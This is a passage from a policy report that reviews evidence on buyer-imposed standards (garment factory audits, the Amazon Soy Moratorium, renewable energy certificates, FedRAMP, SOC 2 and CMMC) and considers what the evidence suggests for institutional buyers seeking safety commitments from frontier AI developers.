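The Alliance's pressure made the committees more active, and compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations. Safety, measured mainly by an independent assessor's checklist, improved by 0.16 standard deviations. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15 to 16 percent. Official injury registers showed slightly more injuries, probably because workers and managers became more willing to report minor ones. A buyer who judged the factories by these registers would have wrongly concluded that safety had worsened. Boudreau found no sign that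 the factories paid for the improvements by cutting wages or jobs, or that they became less productive.

These gains were small and came from the better-managed factories. In the badly managed ones, safety did not improve and workers became less satisfied with their jobs, which fits Locke and colleagues' finding that pressure works better when the supplier can respond. Four or five months later, after the intensive monitoring had ended, the committees were still more active, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

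Boudreau's trial measured only the effect of one additional programme, because the factories in both groups sold to Alliance members and were already going through the Alliance's building inspections. It therefore provides little evidence about whether brand pressure as a whole works. The trial was also far too small and short to detect an effect on deaths. It covered 84 factories for less than a year, and no one died at any of them during that time.

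### Do buyers reward better factories?

A supplier has more reason to follow a code if doing so brings in business. In *Does Compliance Pay?*, Distelhorst and Locke (2018) examined whether it does, using records from a sourcing agent, a company that finds and audits factories for retailers. The records covered more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries between 2009 and 2012. In 2012 the factories that met the agent's code received 64 percent more in orders than those that did not, but they were also larger and better at delivering on time. Distelhorst and Locke therefore also compared orders within the same factory, and found that they rose by about 4 percent on average when a factory moved from failing to passing, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 to 7 percent.

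How much this reward is worth to a factory depends on whether buyers order more goods or pay more for the same goods. A factory with $2.5 million in orders and a 2 percent profit margin earns $50,000. If buyers order 4 percent more goods, it earns another $2,000, which would hardly pay for a new fire door. If they instead pay 4 percent more for the same goods, it earns another $100,000. The agent supplied only the total value of orders, so the true gain could be anywhere between the two. Most of the factories in the data were still failing, so the reward was evidently not enough for them.

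The effect was statistically clear only in clothing, the industry that campaigners had targeted for decades, and not in home furnishings or cookware. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that retailers were protecting their reputations.

Amengual and colleagues found the opposite at a sportswear company they call Active. They matched 6,403 purchase orders, placed between 2012 and mid-2015, with detailed records of violations at its suppliers. When a factory went from the better half to the worse half on violations, its orders in the next season rose by about $243,000. The estimate is imprecise and some versions of the analysis found no clear effect, but none found that Active rewarded improvement. The factory with the false time sheets received five new orders within weeks of the discovery. A year later, when the factory had fixed nearly all of its violations, Active dropped it, mainly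 over quality and late deliveries.

Active did punish the worst factories. It stopped buying from 13 suppliers during the study, ten of them in the worse half on violations. One of the 13 had 21 open violations, and its manager had refused to keep disciplinary records, saying "I will not do this." Active moved much of that factory's work to Latin America, where it paid the same or slightly more. Active used persuasion every day and occasionally dropped a supplier, but did nothing in between, a gap Amengual and colleagues call the "missing middle".

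Staff at Active explained why in interviews. Several departments had to approve each order, usually in a hurry, and the people who checked labour standards did not attend the key meetings. Each product usually came from only one factory, and moving it to another could take months of sampling. Buyers therefore treated labour standards as a pass-or-fail check that someone else had already done.

Distelhorst worked on both studies, and their results may be compatible. The sourcing agent served hundreds of importers and dealt with thousands of factories, so it could shift orders more easily than Active, which had about 70 factories and long relationships with many of them. Some of the 4 percent gain may also be business that improving factories moved from indifferent customers to the agent's customers, which would not increase a factory's total sales. The reward for gradual improvement looks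 small and unreliable.

The threat of losing a customer seems to work better. Amengual and Distelhorst (2025), in *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance*, studied Gap, which gave each factory a numerical audit score and failed those below a fixed line. Factories just below the line are much like those just above it, so the failing grade is the likely cause of any later difference between them. Until 2016, a factory that failed got more advice and more frequent checks. From mid-2016, it got the same help, but Gap's purchasing managers also warned it that Gap could stop buying from it if it failed again.

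Under Gap's new policy, failing an audit raised a factory's chance of passing the next one by 22 percentage points, up from no effect under the old policy. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020, working paper) drew on data from 1,366 factories in 33 countries. Audits by an independent programme confirmed the result, so more lenient marking by Gap's own auditors does not explain it. The finding covers only factories close to the line between passing and failing, and Gap never tried threats without help. Even so, it is the best evidence that an exit threat can change a supplier's behaviour. Surveys cited in the paper suggest that only a small minority of buyers use such penalties.

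### From factories to AI developers

Factory audits work much better for things an inspector can see, such as whether a fire exit is locked, than for things that are not physically visible. Distelhorst and Locke point out that audits are poor at establishing whether workers are free to join a union. Most of what a buyer might ask about developer-level safety is similarly hard to observe. An auditor can test some defences around a model's weights, but would have to rely on the developer's own records to learn whether managers overruled a worrying test result. The false time sheets suggest that auditors could partly remedy this by comparing those records with others that the company keeps for its own purposes, such as logs of when its computers ran the tests.

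The difference in size is probably a bigger obstacle. Gap had sales of $16.6 billion in 2018, while the factories in Distelhorst and Locke's data each received a few million dollars in orders. Active, with $350 million in revenue, had trouble meeting its suppliers' minimum order sizes. A hospital group buying from a frontier developer is in a weaker position than Active was. In manufacturing, the closest match to frontier developers may be giant suppliers such as Foxconn and the shoemaker Yue Yuen. Nguyen (2023) argues in *Hidden Power in Global Supply Chains* that these companies, more than the brands, now run global supply chains.

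Gap's threats worked best on factories with many competitors making the same kind of product. Bangladesh alone has more than 5,000 garment factories, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. Amengual and Distelhorst also found a larger effect on Gap's long-standing suppliers, perhaps because they had more to lose. A developer with a few large, long-standing customers might respond in the same way if it believed they would leave.

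The Accord's shared inspections would suit AI better than they suited clothing. Each factory has its own wiring and exits, so the Accord and the Alliance had to inspect more than a thousand buildings. A frontier developer guards the same model weights for all its customers, so they could share the cost of one good inspection. But the buyers would have to make a binding commitment to act on the results, and Walmart and Gap would not accept binding arbitration even after the Rana Plaza collapse.

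## Satellite and market data: buyer commitments on deforestation and renewable power

Companies that buy soybeans from the Brazilian Amazon could check most of what they needed from satellite images, while clothing brands had to send people into factories to find out whether suppliers kept the rules. The soybean buyers' agreement, the Amazon Soy Moratorium, lasted almost 20 years and has better evidence behind it than most buyer commitments. Most of the large traders left it in early 2026, for reasons that had little to do with whether it worked.

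### How the traders policed farms

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American grain traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to millions of hectares of deforestation. By July, two trade associations whose members handled 90 percent of the Amazon's soy had promised not to buy soy from newly cleared land. They meant the ban to last two years, but kept renewing it and in 2016 extended it indefinitely. They also moved the cut-off date for clearing from July 2006 to July 2008, to match a revision of Brazil's Forest Code.

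Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, describe how a working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies enforced the ban. Each year the group mapped where soy was growing and compared the map with the government's satellite record of deforestation. If soy was growing on land cleared after the cut-off date, the group used the public land register, and sometimes a field visit, to identify whose farm it was, then added the farm to a list that traders had to check before buying. The group monitored only municipalities with a lot of soy, usually more than 5,000 hectares, but by the 2018/19 season its monitoring covered an area equal to 98 percent of the crop, according to Rausch, in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*.

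A farm on the list lost nearly all its possible customers at once, much like a Bangladeshi factory that the Alliance suspended. Few farms risked being listed, and the group found violations on only 1.4 percent of the soy grown in the Amazon.

But the rule applied only to the land where the soy grew, so a farmer could clear forest for cattle elsewhere on the property and go on selling soy. In *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, Gibbs, Rausch, Munger and colleagues (2015) counted at least 627 soy properties in the state of Mato Grosso that had illegally cleared forest during the moratorium. The traders had excluded only 115. Gibbs and colleagues take this as a sign that farmers obeyed the traders more readily than the law, which seems right, but it also means that the traders kept buying from most of the farmers who broke the law.

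### How much forest it saved

Gibbs and colleagues looked at what new soy fields had replaced. In the two years before the moratorium, nearly 30 percent of the expansion replaced forest. By 2014 the share was about 1 percent, although farmers had added 1.3 million hectares of soy in the meantime, mostly on old pasture. In the neighbouring Cerrado, a savanna and woodland region the moratorium did not cover, 11 to 23 percent of each year's expansion still replaced native vegetation.

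This before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the drop in deforestation the traders caused. The Brazilian government was also creating reserves, fining landowners and cutting off their credit, and deforestation had started falling two years before the moratorium began.

Heilmayr and colleagues separated the two using a grid of points two kilometres apart, with satellite data on whether and when each point lost its forest. They relied on the moratorium applying only to soy and only in the Amazon biome, whose edge cuts through several states. Within the Amazon, yearly deforestation on land suitable for soy fell by 0.98 percentage points more than on unsuitable land. Some of that gap might reflect falling crop prices or tougher policing of large farms, so they made the same comparison in the nearby Cerrado, where the gap was 0.42 points. The difference between the two gaps is 0.56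 points. In their full model, which also controls for local conditions, the moratorium's estimated effect is 0.66 points a year, with a margin of error of 0.32.

That is a 35 percent cut in deforestation on soy-suitable land over ten years, or about 18,000 square kilometres of forest. It accounts for roughly a quarter of the total decline on such land since the early 2000s. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and the area saved could be as little as 9,000 square kilometres. But deforestation in the compared areas had moved in parallel before 2006, which makes the estimate more believable.

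The most useful result for other industries is that the traders' threat had no detectable effect where the working group did not monitor and the farmer had not registered the land. Registration without the threat also had no detectable effect. Yearly deforestation fell by 1.53 points where traders were refusing to buy, the working group was monitoring and the land was registered. The government had built the register and the satellite record for its own purposes, so the traders got most of their inspection system cheaply.

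Whether the moratorium worked is disputed. In a University of São Paulo dissertation, Pede compared land on either side of the biome's border and found no statistically significant effect on deforestation for soy. A border comparison may miss effects deeper in the forest, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the 35 percent figure. A commissioned, non-academic study by a Brazilian competition institute has had more political influence. According to Repórter Brasil (2026), a farm lobby used it to argue in court that the moratorium had saved no forest, and specialists consulted by the outlet found flaws in its method.

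### Leakage, cattle and palm oil

A rancher could sell old pasture to a soy farmer and use the money to clear forest 200 kilometres away, and the soy would still pass every check. This displacement is called leakage, and it may also have happened in Bangladesh's garment industry. Heilmayr and colleagues tested for several forms of leakage and found no significant increase in clearing just across the border or for uses other than soy, but they could not rule out effects further away. In *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) accept that some of the pressure may have moved to the Cerrado.

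Leakage gets much worse when only some buyers take part. If half of a region's soy comes from old farmland and half from newly cleared forest, and buyers of half the crop promise to avoid deforestation, they can buy all the soy from the old farmland while everybody else buys the rest, and no farmer changes anything. If buyers of 90 percent of the crop make the same promise, most of the farmers on cleared land have nobody to sell to. When Heilmayr and colleagues wrote, such commitments covered less than half of the soy exported from the Cerrado, which is one reason they expected company promises to achieve less there.

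Slaughterhouses in the Amazon made similar promises about cattle from 2009, with weaker results. Cattle are harder to trace than soy because a calf may be born on one ranch, grow on another and reach the slaughterhouse from a third, and the slaughterhouse usually checks only the last one. Alix-Garcia and Gibbs (2017) found less clearing on some of the ranches covered by the agreements but no overall reduction, because of leakage. Levy and colleagues (2023), however, estimated that the cattle commitments cut deforestation by about 15 percent between 2010 and 2018. Each meat company also runs its own checks and hires its own auditors, which Rausch and colleagues expect to make enforcement less consistent than the single list for soy.

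Palm oil buyers have relied mainly on certification by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, an industry and campaigners' body that approves individual plantations. Carlson and colleagues (2018) compared certified plantations in Indonesia with similar uncertified ones and estimated that certification reduced deforestation by 33 percent, but they found no effect on fires or on the clearing of peatland. Companies had mostly certified older plantations with little forest left to clear, so buyers were largely rewarding growers who had already finished cutting down trees. By 2015 the certified plantations held less than 1 percent of the forest remaining on Indonesia's palm oil estates.

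AI customers could easily make the same mistake. If cautious hospitals and banks switch to the developer with the best safety record while other customers leave it for competitors, the developers may end up exchanging customers without changing their practices.

### Why the traders left

Soy farmers had long objected that the moratorium was stricter than the law. Brazil's Forest Code lets owners in the Amazon clear up to 20 percent of their land, while the traders refused soy from any land cleared after 2008. The farmers' allies first tried to end it through competition law. Brazil's antitrust agency, CADE, investigated whether the traders were acting as a cartel, and in August 2025 its investigators ordered them to suspend the agreement, though the agency's tribunal later postponed the order. (How far competition law limits buyer coalitions in general is a matter for a later section.)

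State tax measures were more effective. In 2024, Mato Grosso passed a law denying tax incentives and public land to companies whose buying rules went beyond legal requirements, and other soy states took similar measures. Brazil's Supreme Court first suspended the Mato Grosso law but later let its main restrictions take effect from 1 January 2026 (STF, *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*, 2025). Major traders withdrew that month. Repórter Brasil reports that they included ADM, Bunge and Cargill and feared losing state incentives worth billions.

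In its final ruling on 12 August 2026, the court held that the moratorium was constitutional and ended the cases against it, including CADE's (O Tempo, *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja*, 2026). It also upheld the states' power to withhold the incentives. *STF valida moratória da soja* (Macia, 2026) quotes Justice Flávio Dino's reasoning that companies may buy soy from whomever they like, but the state need not fit its tax policy to their wishes. Three judges thought the court should have left CADE to decide whether the moratorium was valid.

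The agreement is legal, but most of its members have left. Sá Pessoa (2026) noted in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* that the traders' association spoke of it in the past tense after the ruling. The Mato Grosso growers promised to fight any replacement. Garattoni still described it as abandoned in *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* on 30 November 2026.

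Rausch and colleagues project that the end of the moratorium will lead to the loss of an extra 1.4 million hectares of forest over ten years, give or take 0.67 million. The projection assumes that the 2020 estimate of the moratorium's effect is about right. The researchers also compared the prices that farmers received in areas with and without the moratorium and found no systematic difference, which is evidence against the idea that the traders were using it to hold prices down. The environmental group WWF, which took part in the court case to defend the moratorium, helped to fund the research.

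The moratorium met every condition of the bargaining model in the section on economic theory: a few buyers with most of the market, a believable threat to leave, and a cheap, independent way to check compliance. But it didn't protect buyers from suppliers who could get a government to punish them. The moratorium gave traders some protection for their reputations, but that was no longer enough once membership meant losing a large tax break.

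### Paying for power plants or for certificates

Promises to use renewable electricity have a different problem, because a company can fully keep one without changing how electricity is generated. More than 400 companies have joined RE100, a campaign launched in 2014 whose members commit to using only renewable power. Electricity from different power plants mixes on the grid, so a company can't tell which plant supplied its offices. It relies on contracts to support its claim instead, and two common kinds have very different effects.

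In a *power purchase agreement*, the company promises to buy a plant's output for many years at an agreed price. A hypothetical wind farm might cost $50 million to build and produce 100,000 megawatt-hours a year. A bank may refuse to lend the money if nobody knows what electricity will sell for in a decade. If a company promises to pay $45 per megawatt-hour for 15 years, the wind farm has a dependable income of $4.5 million a year, and the bank may lend. The company risks overpaying if the market price drops to, say, $30.

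The alternative is a *renewable energy certificate*. For each megawatt-hour a renewable plant generates, its owner receives a certificate that it can sell separately from the power. A company can buy 100,000 certificates from a wind farm that has been running for years, perhaps for $3 each, and report zero emissions from its electricity. The wind farm's owner receives $300,000, but the farm would have kept running without it. In emissions accounting, the other customers on the grid are now using slightly dirtier power, though few of them will report the change.

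A payment has what economists call *additionality* if it causes something that would not otherwise have happened. A long contract with a power plant doesn't guarantee this, because the plant may have had other willing customers. But the contract comes early enough, and brings in enough money, to affect whether somebody builds the plant.

Bjørn and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, recalculated emissions from purchased energy for 115 companies with climate targets, leaving out the certificates. The companies had reported a combined fall of about 31 percent between 2015 and 2019, but without the certificates it was about 10 percent. If companies kept using certificates at the same rate, 42 percent of their promised cuts would not be real. The calculation assumes that certificates lead to no new renewable power, which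 is a little harsh but probably close to the truth given the low certificate prices common in those years.

The companies had not broken any rules. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard that most large companies use, lets them match certificates to their consumption over a year. A data centre can therefore cover the electricity it uses at midnight with certificates for solar power generated at noon. In October 2025 the organisation behind the standard proposed that certificates should come from the same hour as the consumption, and from a grid that could have delivered the power. It aimed to finish the revision in 2027.

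Large technology companies disagree about the proposal. Google has been working towards hourly matching for years. Amazon and Meta have backed a rival approach that would credit companies for the emissions their purchases avoid, so they could pay for solar power wherever it replaces the most coal. Critics of hourly matching also worry that the extra cost will discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Xu and colleagues (2024) modelled American grids and found that yearly matching did little to reduce emissions in the long run, while hourly matching could reduce them substantially at a higher price. Both sides accept that the present rules give companies credit for purchases that achieve very little.

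A customer who pays extra for a model because its developer has already done thorough safety tests is buying something like a renewable energy certificate. The payment may encourage more testing later if the developer notices why the customer chose the model. A promise of future income that depends on new tests or better security for the model's weights is closer to a power purchase agreement.

### Promising to buy only safer models

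Vaccine buyers have used this kind of promise. In an *advance market commitment*, buyers pledge money for a product that does not yet exist, or that nobody makes in sufficient quantity, and pay only if it meets a specification. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death among children in poor countries. Manufacturers that agreed to sell later doses cheaply received a higher price for early ones. An independent committee decided whether a vaccine qualified. Suitable vaccines were already close to completion, so the money probably did more to expand production than to spur invention.

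Companies have also made such a pledge when almost all the benefit goes to outsiders. In 2022 Stripe, Alphabet, Meta and others committed $925 million to buying carbon removal (carbon dioxide taken out of the air and stored), which they did not need for their businesses. This shows that firms sometimes pay for externalities, although the sum is small compared with what the same companies spend on computing.

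The AI version could be simpler, because institutional buyers already spend the money. A group of them could announce that from a certain date they will renew contracts only with developers that meet a stated safety condition. In the earlier bargaining example, winning a $200 million measure took 34 buyers, each with a 20 percent chance of leaving. If a public commitment raised that chance to 90 percent, eight buyers would be enough. The group could agree that the commitment takes effect only once eight have signed, so that no buyer risks being the only one to give up a good model.

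Unlike the soy traders, the eight buyers would not need 90 percent of the market, because a developer protects the same model weights for all its customers. Leakage could still occur between developers, because a competitor that skipped the measure could release models sooner and win the customers who had not signed.

The condition would have to cover the developer's conduct as a whole. If it covered only the *models* the group buys, a developer could sell the group a well-tested model while its own staff used a more powerful, untested one, which would repeat the gap in the soy rule. The condition would also have to apply to each new version, because a test of one version is poor evidence about the next, much as a certificate for power generated at noon is poor evidence about electricity used at midnight. And a hospital that gets its AI through Epic would need to know which developer's model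 it was using, or it would be like a slaughterhouse that knows only the last ranch its cattle came from.

Some conditions would be fairly easy to check. An outside body could confirm that it finished testing a model before the release date, and buyers would need only that confirmation and the two dates. The security of a model's weights is harder to check, but a hired team could try to break in and report how far it got, though its findings might not hold after the developer next changed its systems. Test scores for dangerous abilities are less dependable as a condition, because a developer can train a model to do well on a known test without making it much safer.

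Buyers would probably most like to know whether a developer would hold back a profitable model after a bad test result, which no inspector can observe in advance. They could require a written rule for what happens after a failed test, along with access to the records of each release decision. Once a test had failed, they could check whether the developer followed the rule.

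## The record of security requirements imposed on cloud and software vendors

For about fifteen years, large buyers have made cloud and software companies show that their products are secure. This is the closest precedent for asking AI developers to show that they are careful, because some of the vendors are the same and customers have the same trouble seeing what goes on inside these companies.

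When hackers break into a cloud company, the emails and patient records they steal belong to its customers, so a customer who insists on better security is mostly protecting itself.

### One security review for many agencies

In 2011 the Obama administration told federal agencies to use cloud computing wherever they could find a secure and affordable service. Agencies had been vetting cloud services separately and sometimes interpreted the same rules differently. The administration created FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, so that many agencies could rely on one review.

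In the traditional process, the vendor writes a security plan, often more than 800 pages long, and hires an accredited outside firm to test the service against a standard list of controls. An agency that wants the service sponsors it by checking the evidence and deciding whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP's staff then review the file. If they approve it, other agencies can reuse the evidence.

Agencies reuse cloud services' security authorisations. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 300 authorised services in April 2023. The 24 major agencies were using them under 1,478 separate authorisations, or about five per service.

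Approval is expensive, though. Eight vendors gave GAO cost estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million, with an average of about $1.55 million, and some left out their own staff's time. At the 60 percent margin in the earlier bargaining example, a vendor would need about $2.6 million in federal sales to earn back the average cost.

In principle, FedRAMP lets agencies make a threat that a single buyer can't, because an unapproved vendor should lose every federal customer at once, like a factory that the Alliance suspended in Bangladesh. But nine agencies admitted using unauthorised services in late 2022, and GAO found that the White House budget office was not monitoring compliance adequately.

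The reviews were also slow. By late 2024, final approval took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, according to FedRAMP (2025), and only a little over 350 services had passed in 13 years. Vendors also needed permission for significant changes, and a software trade group said getting it took four to twelve months. Delaying an improvement for that long could easily leave the customer less safe.

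FedRAMP also acknowledged that its requirements had effectively forced vendors to build separate government versions, which were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it authorised in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was a government version. This weakens Tillipman's argument that vendors will improve a product for all their customers in order to satisfy the government. An AI developer could likewise run a well-guarded copy of a model for the government, but that would not protect the weights if thieves could steal them from the servers it uses for other customers.

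### What the 20x reform changes

In March 2025, FedRAMP announced 20x, a replacement for its existing authorization process, and opened it to all vendors in June 2026. Vendors can apply without a sponsoring agency. They submit evidence that a computer can check repeatedly, for example that every employee account requires a second login step, rather than a long document describing their security. FedRAMP will stop taking new applications under the old process in June 2027.

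Vendors must also disclose more to their government customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that vendors must file quarterly reports, give 30 business days' notice before a change that brings substantial new security risks, and report the most serious incidents in the most sensitive systems within 15 minutes. Few private customers could negotiate terms like these on their own.

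FedRAMP approvals have become much faster. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, estimated in August 2025 that they took about five weeks on average, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). By late November 2026, the FedRAMP marketplace listed 557 certified services, 37 of them under 20x.

Some of this speed came from FedRAMP's board letting reviewers concentrate on whether agencies had enough information to judge a service's risks, instead of trying to eliminate all risk. FedRAMP now tells buyers that its certificate classes show how much information a vendor has supplied, not how secure the product is. A busy agency may still treat the certificate as proof of security.

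### How SOC 2 became a routine demand

Private buyers settled on common forms of evidence about vendors' security, mostly without a law requiring it. Customers of early cloud companies asked for SAS 70 reports as proof of security, although those reports were designed for controls over financial records. In 2011 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced the SOC 2 report, in which an accountant reports on how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data.

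A Type I report covers whether a company's controls are well designed on a particular date. A Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. The auditor might choose 25 employees who left during that time and check whether the company closed all their accounts promptly.

Demand for the report spread because it suited both buyers and vendors. A buyer can ask for it in one line of a questionnaire, and bank regulators already expect banks to check their vendors. A vendor can show the same report to hundreds of customers, and its salespeople want one because a missing report can hold up a sale. Auditors also ask how a vendor checks its own suppliers, so the demand reaches those suppliers too. Nobody had to organise the buyers, since each benefited from asking.

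OpenAI and Anthropic both offer business customers SOC 2 Type II reports, so ordinary purchasing has already led frontier developers to let outsiders inspect part of what they do. But the vendor pays the auditor, chooses which systems the report covers and writes many of the controls the auditor tests. A clean report on the service that stores customers' prompts need not cover the computers where the developer trains its next model.

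The federal government has begun to rely on private security audits. Since August 2026, vendors have been able to apply for the entry-level FedRAMP certificate with a recent SOC 2 Type II report. They must begin moving to a higher class within 12 months of getting their first federal customer (FedRAMP 2026).

### Defence contractors who assessed themselves

The Pentagon's experience shows the risk of relying on a supplier's word. Its contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. Starting in 2016, it phased in a requirement that they follow NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard with 110 security requirements, and compliance was mandatory by 2017. At first, contractors only had to attest that they complied.

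Inspectors found that many suppliers did not meet the security requirements. Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes a 2019 audit which found that nine contractors had failed to meet many of the requirements, including some of the most basic. A 2022 report on audits of 117 suppliers found hundreds of unmet requirements. In a survey of 300 suppliers that year, 70 percent claimed to comply, but only 13 percent met the minimum. More than four in five of the claims were therefore wrong, even if every compliant firm had claimed compliance.

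This is not a controlled experiment, and some contractors may have misunderstood the requirements rather than lied about meeting them. The distinction matters little to a buyer, because the attestation was unreliable either way.

In 2019 the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would require contractors to pass an outside assessment before winning certain contracts. After complaints about cost and about giving private assessors too much power, the Pentagon cut the number of contractors needing an outside assessment from 221,286 to 78,085. Schoemaker reports estimated yearly costs of $14,300 for a self-assessment and $37,000 for an outside assessment with certification. Across 80,000 firms, the difference comes to about $1.8 billion a year, not including the cost of fixing security problems.

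The Pentagon began requiring self-assessments in new contracts on 10 November 2025 and planned to add outside assessments a year later (full timetable in Morgan Lewis, 2026). In 2025, SecurityWeek quoted the head of CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, as saying that 80,000 firms needed the certificate and only 270 had it.

On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments and began a 60-day review. It feared that the requirement would drive many companies out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). Contractors must still protect the data and assess themselves, the arrangement that had worked so badly before. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which most responding contractors had the certificate or were still working towards it.

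The Pentagon could manage without almost any one of these suppliers, but not without thousands of them at once. By contrast, there are few frontier AI developers, and a buyer may badly need a particular one. But the small number makes inspection affordable. If a thorough inspection cost $5 million, inspecting six developers would cost $30 million a year, about 1 percent of the cost of outside assessments for 80,000 contractors.

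### A signed form after SolarWinds

In 2020 the US government discovered that Russian hackers had got into federal agencies through software from SolarWinds. The hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's updates, which customers installed because they trusted the vendor. The Biden administration responded with an executive order in May 2021, and in September 2022 it told agencies to collect signed statements from software vendors confirming that they followed certain secure development practices. The standard form for these statements was ready in March 2024.

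The White House budget office withdrew the mandate less than two years later, on 23 January 2026, calling it "unproven and burdensome" and saying it put compliance ahead of real investment in security (Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026)). Individual agencies may still ask for the form.

SAFECode, a software industry group, did not find the attestation form especially burdensome. Its executive director, Lipner, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group's main concern had been that the form covered only some of the practices in the underlying federal framework. He thought almost any company with a mature security programme would already meet the framework. If so, the form put little burden on careful vendors but probably didn't change their practices much. Its value depended on whether careless vendors improved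 before signing, and the Pentagon's experience suggests that many would have signed without improving.

Legal penalties can make a vendor's signed statement about its security more credible. In 2021 the Justice Department said it would use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to pursue contractors that misrepresented their security. In December 2025 it announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about a cloud product. She has pleaded not guilty.

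The form's short life is also evidence against the claim in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* that purchasing requirements survive changes of government better than standalone AI laws do. The Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into the federal purchasing regulations (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026), then ended the mandate with a memo of only four paragraphs.

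### Microsoft and the government's leverage

Microsoft is a better test than a small defence contractor of buyers' influence over frontier AI developers, because the US government depends on Microsoft's email and office software. Agencies have had some success in changing the company's conduct, but only on certain matters.

In mid-2023, Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid Microsoft for a more expensive plan, whose logs recorded when someone opened a message. Customers on cheaper plans did not have those logs, so they could not have found the intrusion this way.

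CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, pressed Microsoft to stop charging extra for this basic evidence. In July, about a week after disclosing the attack, Microsoft agreed to give customers on standard plans the more detailed logs at no extra cost. It also extended the standard log storage period from 90 to 180 days. Federal agencies began receiving the expanded logs in early 2024, and private customers benefited too.

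The logs were unusually easy to win, and no agency had to leave Microsoft to get them. Microsoft already had the product, and every customer could check whether the logs had arrived. The company was also under heavy public criticism, so the episode doesn't show that agencies could have got the same result in an ordinary contract negotiation.

The cause of the intrusion was harder for customers to see. The hackers had a digital key that Microsoft used to approve logins to consumer accounts, and a flaw in Microsoft's software let them use it to open business and government email too. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and private experts, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and still did not know how the hackers got it. It had stopped replacing such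 keys in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage.

FedRAMP had reviewed and authorised the government email service, but this did not prevent an attack that used a key from Microsoft's consumer business. The attack suggests that a buyer may need to examine more than the product it is buying, even if it only wants to protect itself.

Microsoft responded by saying it would prioritize security over new features and by tying part of its senior executives' pay to security. The Cyber Safety Review Board could only make recommendations, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

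The government fared much worse in a longer dispute with Microsoft over GCC High, a cloud service for especially sensitive government data. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reconstructed FedRAMP's review of the service from internal records and interviews. The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020. FedRAMP then asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. After three years, 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP still did not have what it wanted, and it ended the review in October 2023.

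Microsoft disputes this account and says it supplied comprehensive documentation. Its main representative said FedRAMP had no standard for the drawings it kept rejecting. Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided that level of detail.

The rules had let agencies use the service while FedRAMP reviewed it. By 2024, several agencies and defence companies such as Boeing were using it, and Justice Department officials were pressing for approval. A new review team reported a "lack of confidence" in its ability to judge the service's security. FedRAMP still approved the service on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies, partly because refusing would have disrupted the agencies already using it.

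In the earlier bargaining model, the chance that the government would leave was close to zero by then, so its enormous spending gave it little leverage. An agency that wants evidence from an AI developer should therefore get it before thousands of employees depend on the developer's model.

Microsoft hired and paid the outside assessors, as FedRAMP's rules required. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two assessment firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted they could not get enough information from Microsoft to assess the service properly. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet.

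### Did security improve, or only the paperwork?

Some of the requirements led to engineering work. Eight vendors told GAO that they had to make costly and time-consuming changes to meet FedRAMP's requirements, and two of them had to change how they encrypted data. At least some of this work was probably useful.

FedRAMP now describes its older certificates as "based primarily on a review of filed paperwork", and one incident suggests that such a review can miss whether a vendor can be reached in an emergency. In September 2025, FedRAMP sent messages about an emergency security directive to vendors that had passed its security reviews. FedRAMP (2026) reports that the messages "systematically failed" to reach them because vendors had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP has since made a working inbox a condition of certification and tests it every quarter, which is probably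 a better check than asking vendors to describe their inboxes.

None of this measures whether hackers now steal less. Counting known breaches would not answer that question, because better logs reveal intrusions that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Large buyers have certainly made vendors document their security and made some of them improve it, but the evidence that fewer attacks succeed is weak.

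### CSET's lessons, and the limits for AI

Schoemaker draws on the defence and FedRAMP experience to advise the government on buying AI. He recommends sorting AI systems by risk and paying for audits only where the risk justifies them. He also recommends training purchasing staff before the rules take effect. The Pentagon did not formalise its training for them until 2020, three years after the contractors' requirements became mandatory. He says contracts should require vendors to report AI incidents, and that outside auditors can supply scarce expertise but the government should make the final decision.

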